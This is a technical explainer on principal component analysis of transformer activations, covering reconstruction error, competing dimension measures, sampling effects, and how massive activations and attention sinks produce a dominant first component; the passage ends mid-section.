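# Low-rank approximation of transformer activations by principal components

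## Activations, principal components and reconstruction error

Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama are transformers, neural networks that represent each small piece of text as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Across a large sample of text, some of these numbers rise and fall together, and the more they do, the better a shorter list can approximate the full vector. Low-rank approximation finds that shorter list, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that goes back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling in the early twentieth century. PCA finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and the analyst keeps the first k of them.

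PCA of a model's activations might show that 300 of 768 components account for most of the variance, though this claim depends on what "most" means. PCA by itself does not support two stronger conclusions that people draw from such a result: that the model could work without the other 468 components, and, stronger still, that it has a simple, low-dimensional structure that a person might hope to understand.

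### From text to an activation matrix

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a unit from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces a token's path through the network. The model looks up a starting vector with d entries for the token and passes it through a stack of layers, or blocks, which may number 12 or 96 or more. Each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Each component adds an output with d entries to the token's running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into probabilities for the next token.

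The number d is the width of the model. It is 512 in the original 2017 transformer, 768 in GPT-2 small, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

An activation is the vector that the network computes for one token at one place, such as the output of attention in layer 15 or the residual stream after that layer. It depends on the token's context. The word "bank" starts from the same vector in sentences about a pond and about a loan, but by the middle of the network the two activations differ.

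To study one place in the network, a researcher runs text through the model, records the activation there for each of n tokens, and stacks these vectors as the rows of an activation matrix with n rows and d columns. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) also analyse this matrix in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Normally n is far larger than d. The rank of the matrix is the number of dimensions its rows span, and it cannot exceed d.

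Real activation matrices nearly always have full rank or close to it, because every direction contains some variation. "Low-rank" therefore means approximately low-rank. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, describes a cloud of points so flat that it resembles a sheet of paper. The sheet has some thickness, but treating that thickness as zero introduces almost no error.

### Two routes to the principal components

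PCA starts by subtracting the mean. Let μ be the average activation, and let X be the centred activation matrix, whose rows are x − μ. The covariance matrix is then

C = XᵀX / n.

The covariance matrix of d-dimensional activations is d × d. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the activation vector, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries.

Now take any direction in activation space, in the form of a vector a of length 1. The variance of the activations along that direction is aᵀCa, and the first principal component is the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the unit length. One maximises aᵀCa − λ(aᵀa − 1), sets the derivative to zero, and obtains

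Ca = λa.

So a must be an eigenvector of C, a direction that C stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ shows that the eigenvalue λ is the variance along a. The first principal component is thus the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The next is the direction of greatest variance among all those perpendicular to the first, which is the eigenvector belonging to λ₂, and so on until there are d of them. Their variances add up to the total variance of the original entries. (Statisticians often reserve the term "principal component" for the new coordinates. In work on neural networks it usually means the direction.)

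A toy example from Feucht uses vectors with two entries instead of 768. For 800 random points, the variances along the two axes are about 0.95 and 3.43, and the covariance is about −0.88. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are about 3.71 and 0.67. The first principal component, which points roughly along (−0.30, 0.95), accounts for about 3.71 of the total variance of 4.38, or 85%, compared with 78% for the second original axis.

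The other route to the same directions never forms C. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition (SVD),

X = UDVᵀ,

where the columns of U and of V are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1) and D is diagonal. The entries on the diagonal of D are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, none of them negative. Substitute this into the definition of C. The product UᵀU is the identity matrix and drops out, which leaves C = VD²Vᵀ / n. That is an eigendecomposition of C. The columns of V are the principal components, and λⱼ = σⱼ² / n. Software often divides by n − 1 instead of n, a difference that cancels as soon as one takes shares of the total.

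A component's variance is proportional to the square of its singular value, so a component with 100 times the variance of another has a singular value only 10 times as large. The same spectrum therefore looks much flatter in singular values than in variances, which explains some of the disagreements between published dimension counts.

### What k components lose

Truncation to k components keeps the coordinates of each activation along the first k principal components and throws away the rest. With Vₖ for the first k columns of V, the truncated activation is

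x̂ = μ + VₖVₖᵀ(x − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean, computes k coordinates, turns them back into a vector with d entries and adds the mean back. Because the truncated vector still has d entries, one can put it back into the network, but all truncated vectors lie in a k-dimensional affine subspace.

Could a cleverer choice of k directions do better? Not by the measure of squared error. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, settled the matter for psychologists, who wanted to explain the scores of many people on many tests by a few underlying factors. Their theorem concerns all matrices of rank k. The one closest to X, by the sum of squared differences between entries, comes from taking the SVD of X and replacing all but the k largest singular values by zero. The squared error that remains is the sum of the squares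 of the singular values removed:

‖X − Xₖ‖² = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …

The best matrix is unique unless σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are equal, in which case there is a tie over which direction to keep.

*The Eckart–Young–Mirsky Theorem* (Shiozaki, 2026) gives a short modern proof using Weyl's inequality, which holds for any two matrices A and B of the same shape: σᵢ₊ⱼ₋₁(A + B) ≤ σᵢ(A) + σⱼ(B). Let B be any rank-k approximation of X, so that σₖ₊₁(B) = 0. Applying the inequality to X = (X − B) + B with j = k + 1 gives σᵢ₊ₖ(X) ≤ σᵢ(X − B). The largest singular value of the error X − B is therefore at least σₖ₊₁(X), the next is at least σₖ₊₂(X), and so on. Squaring and adding these shows that the total squared error is at least σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …, which is the error that truncation achieves.

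Dividing this error by the total, and using λⱼ = σⱼ² / n, gives the relative squared error:

(λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) = 1 − (variance explained by the first k components).

The relative squared error of the reconstruction is the discarded share of the variance. If k components explain 99% of the variance, the relative squared error is 0.01. The relative error is larger when measured as a length, because the root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.01, or a tenth, of the root-mean-square distance of the activations from their mean. If the components explain 90% of the variance, it is nearly a third of that distance.

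The denominator is the spread of the activations around their mean. If the mean vector is long, dividing by the squared length of the raw activations instead would make the same reconstruction look better. The figure is also an average over tokens, and activations far from the mean count most. A token whose activation lies mainly in the discarded directions can lose nearly all of it in the reconstruction, even when the average is very good.

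### Activations are not weights

The SVD applies to any matrix, and researchers also use it on a model's weights, which are set during training and don't change with the input text. Feucht warns against assuming that the two uses are connected just because the algebra is the same. Activations depend on the text as well as the weights. A model with full-rank weights produces a low-rank activation matrix if its input is the same ten sentences repeated many times.

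There is a relation in one direction. Suppose a component multiplies its input Z by a weight matrix W to produce the output O = ZW. The rank of O cannot exceed the rank of W, so a low-rank W forces low-rank outputs. The converse fails, since the narrowness may come from Z. Wang and colleagues separate the two influences for attention, where Z holds the combined results of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and W is the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. For a direction e of length 1, let v = We. Then

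variance of O along e = ‖v‖² × variance of Z along v.

The factor ‖v‖² measures how much the weights amplify or suppress the direction, and the other factor measures how much the data vary along it. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the weight matrix was found to compress the attention output further than the heads' results alone would. But a low-rank output does not make the residual stream low-rank, because the stream is the sum of the starting vector and many outputs.

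Papers sometimes use the same terms for activation matrices and weight matrices. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses one measure of dimension for hidden activations and weight matrices, with a separate formula for each. Feucht notes that a well-known paper on linear representations computes its covariance from the rows of the model's output vocabulary matrix, without using any text.

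### Counting dimensions

The spectrum of an activation matrix is a list of d variances. There are several ways to boil it down to one number.

The simplest count of dimensions is the smallest k for which the first k components explain a chosen share of the variance. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, uses a share of 90%. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common but subjective cut-off. This count has a direct meaning because it fixes the reconstruction error, but it can be smaller than the number of dimensions in which the data vary. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences built from five independent processes, for which theory allows two layouts of the activations. One layout tracks all five processes jointly and varies in 242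 dimensions, yet 135 components explain 95% of its variance. The other tracks them separately and needs 10 components, about as many as the trained networks needed. This gap is so wide that the choice of 95% hardly matters, but the choice could decide the result if the two counts were closer.

The participation ratio avoids a cut-off. From the variances λᵢ one computes

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If m components have equal variance and the others have none, PR equals m. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) interprets PR as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum, and traces it to physics and to neuroscience, where it describes the activity of neuron populations. If one of the m variances shrinks slightly, PR falls to a value between m − 1 and m, while the rank stays m. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) therefore describes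 PR as a softer lower bound on the rank.

Effective rank also uses the whole spectrum, but by way of entropy. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of rank for signal processing that could take fractional values, so that an algorithm could reduce it gradually. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, and define

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

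The result lies between 1 and the true rank, and equals the true rank only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Rotating the data or multiplying them by a constant leaves it unchanged.

All these measures roughly agree when the variance is spread evenly over some number of directions and is zero in the rest. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, in a model of width 768, one component could carry 97% of the variance while the other 767 share the remaining 3% equally, about 0.0039% each.

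One component is enough to explain 90%, 95% or 97% of the variance. Reaching 99% requires another 2 percentage points from the 767 small components, which together account for 3. Two thirds of 767 is 511.3, so 512 small components are needed, or 513 components including the large one. The participation ratio is 1 / (0.97² + 767 × 0.000039²), which is about 1.06, since the second term is negligible.

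The effective rank is computed from the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. When the variances are scaled to sum to 1, the large component has a singular value of 0.985, and the 767 small ones have 0.00625 each, or 4.80 in total. The large component therefore holds 97% of the variance but only 17% of the sum of singular values. The entropy is 5.97, which gives an effective rank of about 390.

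| Spectrum (d = 768) | Components for 90% | Components for 99% | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal variances, the rest zero | 90 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of component i proportional to 1/i | 373 | 715 | 32 | 608 |
| 97% on one component, the rest even | 1 | 513 | 1.06 | 390 |

The middle row shows that the participation ratio and effective rank can disagree even when the variances decline smoothly, without one exceptionally large component. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the largest dominate it, while effective rank takes their square roots, which gives the small ones more weight. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) likewise notes that entropy is more sensitive to heavy tails than a ratio of second moments is. Spectra like the one in the bottom row occur in real transformers, mostly because of massive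 activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few token positions.

The term "effective rank" can itself refer to different quantities. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) computes the entropy from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are variances, instead of from singular values. On the 97% spectrum, this version gives about 1.4 where the other gives 390. Both values are correct, because Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any matrix, and 390 is the effective rank of the activation matrix while 1.4 is that of its covariance matrix. They also interpret effective rank as the average number of significant coefficients needed to describe a random vector, but their argument uses vectors whose variances are the σᵢ. The variances of activations are proportional to σᵢ², so the interpretation applies to the covariance version. The figure of 390 is better read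 as an index of how even the spectrum is than as the number of components sufficient for a given purpose.

The matrix in the bottom row needs very few directions to capture 90% of the variance, but two thirds of the available directions to capture 99%. Whether it counts as "low-rank" therefore depends on the measure and the accuracy required, and the term is meaningful only when both are specified.

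### Perplexity and sparse autoencoders

Accuracy need not mean squared error, either. What matters to a user of the model is how well it predicts text, and truncation may damage that by more or less than the lost variance suggests. The standard yardstick comes from training. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Large Language Models*, training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over N tokens:

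perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a model spread its probability evenly over 20 candidate tokens at every step, and the correct token was always among them, its perplexity would be 20. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.1 increases perplexity by about 10%, from about 20.1 to 22.2. Perplexities can be compared fairly only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, as is always the case for one model before and after truncation.

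PCA is also limited because it uses the same k directions for every token, whatever accuracy is chosen. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a learned dictionary, so different tokens can use different directions. The dictionary can contain many more than d directions.

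## Choosing the activations and the sample

A component count describes a particular activation matrix, so two researchers who build that matrix differently can get very different counts from the same model. They make most of the choices before any computation, and the right choice usually depends on how they will use the count.

### Places, layers and tokens

Which activations to measure depends on whether the goal is to learn what attention contributes (the attention output) or to compress everything that one layer passes to the next (the residual stream). The two can give quite different answers. Wang and colleagues found far fewer effective dimensions in attention outputs than in the residual stream.

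Pooling several layers into one matrix gives a single set of components for following a token through the whole network. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) does this for Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a sample of 8,000 tokens across the starting vectors and all twelve layers. Activations grow longer with depth, so the study first scales each layer to the same size. The number of components that suits the pooled data can't be assumed to suit any one layer. The first 16 components hold 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance of the starting vectors, 79% in the middle of the network and 52% at the output.

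Within a layer, one can keep the activations at every token or only at the last token of each prompt. Keeping every token yields many vectors for little compute, but Wang and colleagues note that activations from the same document are often highly correlated. A thousand tokens from one article therefore provide less information than a thousand tokens from a thousand articles. The model predicts the continuation from the last token. Keeping only that token gives one vector per text, whatever its length, so the sample is small. If every prompt ends with the same word or punctuation mark, the vectors will also vary less than those from ordinary text.

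The first token needs separate treatment because it often carries massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that leaving this token out cut the first component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%.

### Centring and scaling

Some researchers skip the step of subtracting the mean. If R is the matrix of raw activations, then

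RᵀR / n = C + μμᵀ,

and PCA without centring finds the eigenvectors of this sum instead of those of C. When the mean vector μ is long, the first component points roughly along it. Suppose that the total variance is 100 and the squared length of the mean is 300. The direction of the mean then accounts for at least 300 of the 400 units, or 75%, even if the activations hardly vary in that direction.

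PCA without centring is useful for some tasks. In *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, Ning and Rangaraju (2025) aimed to shrink an image classifier by rotating its activations and deleting whole dimensions. Deleting a dimension removes its mean as well as its variation, so they looked for dimensions with a small average square, which PCA finds when the data are not centred. For truncation as defined above, centring is better. It requires storing one extra vector, and at the same k its squared error on the fitted data is never larger, because centred PCA can choose any k-dimensional affine subspace, including those through the origin.

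"Centring" can also mean subtracting the average of each vector's entries from those entries. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* distinguishes the two operations, which in general give different participation ratios.

Another option is to scale every activation to length 1, which stops long vectors from dominating the squared error. This is similar to how most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP component. But the original length still affects the model's computation, because each component adds its output to the unscaled vector. A 5% error on the unit-length vectors may also not be 5% on the originals.

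### Broad text or narrow prompts

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, studied six models with sets of 200 prompts on simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Each prompt contained five solved examples and one unanswered question. They collected the residual stream for all tokens at all layers, scaled each vector to length 1 and centred the columns. Thirty components explained 40 to 90% of the variance, in models with a width of around 5,000.

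Such prompts are very repetitive. The markers "Q:" and "A:" always come in the same order, and when Lee and Vijayan plotted the vectors along three of the components, questions, separators and answers formed distinct clusters. Some of the variance therefore comes from differences between kinds of token. Centring all layers together would also leave the differences between the layers' means in the data. The 30 components may well describe what these models do during these tasks, which is what Lee and Vijayan wanted to know, but they are poor evidence of how many dimensions the models use in general. Estimating that requires broad text, such as the mixture of web pages, code and scientific papers that Wang and colleagues used.

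### How many vectors

Centred vectors add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the others, and a sample of n centred vectors has rank at most n − 1. This limit applies to each matrix separately. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes the effective rank of each batch of tokens and averages over batches, so the average cannot exceed the number of tokens in a batch, however many batches there are.

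Having more vectors than dimensions removes this limit but not the distortion. Suppose the activations were pure noise, with a variance of 1 in every direction. No direction would be better than any other, and 90% of the variance would need 90% of the components. In a finite sample, however, some directions vary more than others by chance, and PCA picks out exactly those. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) credits Marchenko and Pastur with the law for this case, which they established in 1967. When n and d are both large, the sample variances spread over the interval from

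(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²,

as *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) sets out. Take d = 4,096. With 8,192 tokens, d/n is 0.5, and the variances run from about 0.09 to 2.9, although every true value is 1. With ten million tokens they run from 0.96 to 1.04.

The same law shows how much a small sample lowers the component count for pure noise. Explaining 90% of the variance actually takes 3,687 components, but a sample of 8,192 tokens gives a count of about 2,720, roughly a quarter too low. Ten million tokens give about 3,670.

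Real activations have some directions with much more variance than others, and PCA finds these more easily. In the simplest model of this situation, one direction has variance 1 + θ and all the others have variance 1. Write γ for d/n. If θ is no larger than √γ, the first sample component is nearly perpendicular to the true direction. If θ is larger, the squared cosine of the angle between them is approximately

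(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ).

For a direction with twice the variance of the rest (θ = 1), this is one third with 8,192 tokens and 0.999 with ten million. Errors in the variances and errors in the directions are thus separate problems. Johnstone and Paul, as summarised in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026), call the error in the directions eigenvector inconsistency and list it alongside the spreading and bias of the eigenvalues. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) shows that when dimensions far outnumber samples and a single direction dominates, the first component can be reliable while all the others are close to useless.

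For the participation ratio there is a handy rule. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* derives it for brain recordings, where both the stimuli and the neurons are samples from something larger. In a language model one can record every entry of the vector, and the rule then reduces to

1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/n + 1/PR(true).

If the true value is 300, 200 vectors give about 120 and 10,000 vectors give about 291. The rule assumes vectors of similar length, so it fails when there are massive activations. The same work tested a corrected estimator on the last-token activations of Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With fewer sentences, the ordinary estimate fell but the corrected one stayed almost constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low at every layer, but it still rose towards the middle layers and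 then fell. A small sample can therefore be enough to compare layers if n is the same for each.

A direct check is to repeat the analysis on fresh text. Wang and colleagues did this five times for one attention output, using a different ten million tokens each time, and found a mean effective rank of 2,523.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Few studies can process that much text, but anyone can recompute the effective rank on a quarter and a half of the sample to see whether it is still rising as the sample grows.

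### Fitted sample or held-out text

Two samples can need the same number of components even when the components themselves differ. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) gives an example using gradients, which record how the loss would respond to a small change in the activation. The algebra is the same as for activations. Bell took 400 short passages of Wikipedia text and split them into two halves, using Mistral-7B, whose width is 4,096. In each half, the 128 leading directions held about 99% of the total. But the 128 directions from the first half held only 6.7% of the total in the second, compared with an average of 3.1% for a random set of 128 directions.

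The remedy is to compute μ and the components on one set of documents and the error on another:

held-out share = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖².

Delisle and Tan use a ratio of this kind, with the mean of the training sample as the reference. The split should keep each document entirely within one set, because putting neighbouring tokens in different sets would make the sets too similar. Error on the fitted sample measures only how compactly one can store those particular vectors.

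Sample sizes in published work range from hundreds to millions. The table's last column gives the interval that pure noise of variance 1 would fill at each sample size.

| Work and model | Vectors | Width | Vectors per dimension | Sample variances of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan, GPT-2 | 5,000,000 | 768 | 6,510 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000,000 | 4,096 | 2,441 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
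| Bell, GPT-2 Small (gradients) | 2,000 | 768 | 2.6 | 0.14 to 2.6 |
| *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Llama 3 | 483 | 4,096 | 0.12 | 3.7 to 15.3, the rest zero |
| Bell, Mistral-7B (gradients) | 200 | 4,096 | 0.05 | 12.4 to 30.5, the rest zero |

The intervals in the top two rows are somewhat too narrow because the law assumes independent vectors, and tokens from the same document are not independent.

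### A rank of 57 from 200 prompts

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more polite. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that many different steering vectors have the same effect, so there is no unique politeness direction. The proof concerns the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the activation changes the model's output scores. If some directions leave the scores unchanged, adding any of them to a steering vector gives a different vector that works equally well.

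To show that many directions in activation space are inert, one study measured the rank of the activations from 200 prompts. It found 57, 59 and 63 singular values above 0.01 at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that about 94% of the space is inert.

A rank of 57 leaves 98.6% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but the paper gives 94.3%, which would be correct for 1,000 dimensions. The figure for the other model, Qwen2.5-3B, also matches 1,000 dimensions. Its rank of 139 and stated width of 2,048 should leave 93%, but the paper gives 86%. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not explain the 1,000.

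They also don't give the number of vectors. They define the activation at the final token of the prompt, which suggests one vector per prompt and 200 in all. In that case the rank could not have exceeded 200, so at least 95% of the dimensions would have looked empty regardless of the model. With 1,000 vectors, about 76% would have looked empty for the same reason.

The cutoff adds to the problem because singular values grow with the square root of n, so a fixed threshold of 0.01 is stricter for a small sample than for a large one. With 200 vectors, it corresponds to a variance of 0.0000005. Its strictness also depends on the scale of the activations. Elsewhere in the paper, the threshold is instead a fraction of the largest singular value. Such choices can change the count several-fold. In *CAST* (2025), an analysis of how GPT-2's layers transform their inputs, the rank at one layer rose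 from 64 to 507 as the threshold fell from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁸.

But even a perfect count would show only where activations vary. The proof requires directions that don't affect the output, and a model may respond strongly to a push in a direction that its activations seldom take. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not measure the Jacobian's null space directly. The result of one of their tests also fits badly with the idea that most directions are inert. They added a perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector and measured how far the output scores moved. The extra vector moved the scores 85 to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

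The figure of 57 shows only that the activations from these prompts varied by more than a very small amount in at least 57 directions. It doesn't set an upper limit on the dimensions Llama uses with other text, or show that the remaining dimensions have no effect. The proof is still valid because it needs only one direction without effect, but a count of activation dimensions cannot establish that one exists.

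### What to report

A reader can interpret a component count only if its authors state:

- the model and its width, the exact place and layer, and how they pooled layers if they did;
- the source of the text, the number of documents, and which token positions they kept;
- the number of vectors in each matrix they decomposed;
- whether they centred or rescaled the vectors, and how they treated outliers;
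- the measure of dimension and its cutoff, including whether the cutoff is absolute or relative and whether it applies to variances or singular values;
- the error on documents that played no part in the fit;
- how much the count changes with a second sample or a smaller one.

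## When one component carries most of the variance

In the middle layers of many language models, a single principal component accounts for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan measured its share in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran Wikipedia text through each model in passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded the residual stream after a middle layer for five million tokens. They then subtracted the mean and computed the first component from 50,000 of the vectors. It explained 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, 93 to 97% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and most of the Pythia models, and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Keeping enough components to explain 99% of the variance would therefore mean keeping only one for Qwen's middle layer.

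Training produces this component. Untrained copies of Pythia-160M, run on the same text as the trained model, have no comparable component. In the trained model, its share of the variance climbs steeply over the first few layers, stays near 93%, and drops at the end.

| Place in Pythia-160M (layers numbered from 0) | Share of first component, trained | Share in three untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
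| Starting vectors | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 5 | 92.8% | 3.7–4.4% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

### Massive activations and attention sinks

The cause is massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of them, defining a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median size. In Llama-2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, of which at most four are massive. The largest is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The massive values always occur in the same two of the vector's 4,096 entries, and only at the first token and the first full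 stop or newline. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token, while in Mistral-7B they also occur at commas and at words with little meaning, such as "of".

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early MLPs. In Llama-2-7B the MLP of the second layer writes them, and in Qwen2.5-7B those of the fourth and fifth. For each affected entry, the MLP's output is approximately

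λ(sᵀh)²,

where h is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Nearly the same s serves all the affected entries, so they grow together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along s, and for them the output stays small.

The first token's vector nearly always lines up with s. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it whatever the text, and this map turns its vector towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary token in first position, over 98% of them acquired massive activations, in all seven models. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so their vectors turn towards s in a similar way. The residual stream then carries the massive activations forward, because later layers add far smaller amounts to those entries. Near the end of the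 network, one or a few components write values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

Models use these tokens as attention sinks. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each visible token, and turns the results into weights that must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. A sink is a token that receives the surplus weight. Normalisation, the rescaling of each vector before attention, helps to create sinks because it shrinks everything in a massive vector except the few huge entries. All such tokens therefore end up with almost the same key, and a head can learn queries that match it. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, add that the vector a head copies from a sink is close to zero, so attending to the sink has almost no effect.

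Researchers found the parts of this account separately. *Mind the Spike* (2026) credits Clark and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2024) with observing that first tokens attract attention because of their position, not their content. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between activations, which is the same problem in a different measure. Dettmers and colleagues described "outlier features" in 2022, but these are large at many tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that they did not overlap with the entries that have massive activations in two Llama-2 models. Sun, Chen and colleagues also linked massive activations to attention sinks. That link has since become more complicated, because *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks in some models that behave differently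 from the one at the start.

A model can have attention sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a normalisation step at the output of each component of the model reduced it to 520, while the rate of attention sinks barely changed (44.7% against 46.0%) and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. The dominant first principal component is therefore largely a side effect of where the designers placed the normalisation, and is weak evidence of how complex language is.

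### How 1% of the tokens can supply 96% of the variance

Suppose that a fraction f of the tokens lie at a distance D from the centre of the ordinary tokens, all in the same direction, and that each group has a variance W around its own centre. The total variance is then

f(1 − f)D² + W.

The variance in the first term lies along a single line, so the first component's share of the total is at least f(1 − f)D² / (f(1 − f)D² + W). If one token in a hundred is extreme, and D is 50 times the root-mean-square spread of the ordinary tokens, the first term is 24.75 times W, so the first component carries at least 96% of the variance.

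For small f, the ratio of variance along this line to variance elsewhere is nearly proportional to f. Since the extreme tokens mostly occur near the start of a text, they should make up a smaller share of longer contexts, and Delisle and Tan's measurements fit this prediction well. In Pythia-160M, the first component held 88% of the variance with contexts of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. These correspond to ratios of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49, so the ratio falls about fourfold each time the context length quadruples. The choice of context length can therefore also change a layer's spectrum.

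Centring does not remove the effect, because the extreme tokens remain far from the mean. Without centring, the argument is even shorter. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues consider a matrix X with one huge row x₀, whose squared length is M. Let R be the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows, and α the share of R that lies along x₀. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all directions v of length 1. Choosing v along x₀ gives

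σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The squared singular values sum to M + R, so when M is much larger than R, the first direction must account for almost all of that sum, even if α is zero.

### Compression valleys

This inequality may explain the compression valley, in which the entropy of the spectrum falls sharply in the middle layers of language models and recovers towards the end. Skean and colleagues, who had found this pattern, suggested that the models discard irrelevant information in those layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters and found that the valley starts where the first token's vector suddenly grows. Across six of these models, layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9.

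They also tested the cause directly by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B, leaving all other tokens alone. The normalised entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models the sinks survived the same treatment, so massive activations are more firmly linked to low entropy than to sinks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still describe the middle layers as a compression phase. They point out that simple classifiers trained on activations work best at middle depth, and argue that a low-dimensional representation makes classification easier. But their own theorem undercuts the use of entropy as evidence for compression. If 999 of 1,000 token vectors are mutually perpendicular and equal in length, and the remaining vector's squared length is 1,000 times the combined squared length of the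 others, the exponential of the entropy is 1.015. This looks like extreme compression, yet the 999 ordinary vectors are as spread out as possible.

Delisle and Tan's results also count against the compression account. They trained classifiers for topic, sentiment and emotion on middle-layer activations in eight models. Accuracy was 79 to 86% with the full activations, practically the same without the first component, and 38 to 40% with the first component alone. The information these classifiers use lies outside the direction that produces the valley.

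### Correcting the reconstruction error

A dominant component also makes reconstructions look better than they are. Let w₁ be its share of the variance and E the relative squared error of a reconstruction. Call the relative error along the first component E₁ and the relative error in everything outside it E₂. The two parts of the error are perpendicular, so their squares add up:

E = w₁E₁ + (1 − w₁)E₂.

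Reconstruction methods that minimise squared error get the dominant component almost exactly right, because mistakes there cost the most. Sparse autoencoders even spend several dictionary directions on it. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found some whose only apparent role is to rebuild the first component. With E₁ close to zero, the equation becomes

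E₂ ≈ E / (1 − w₁).

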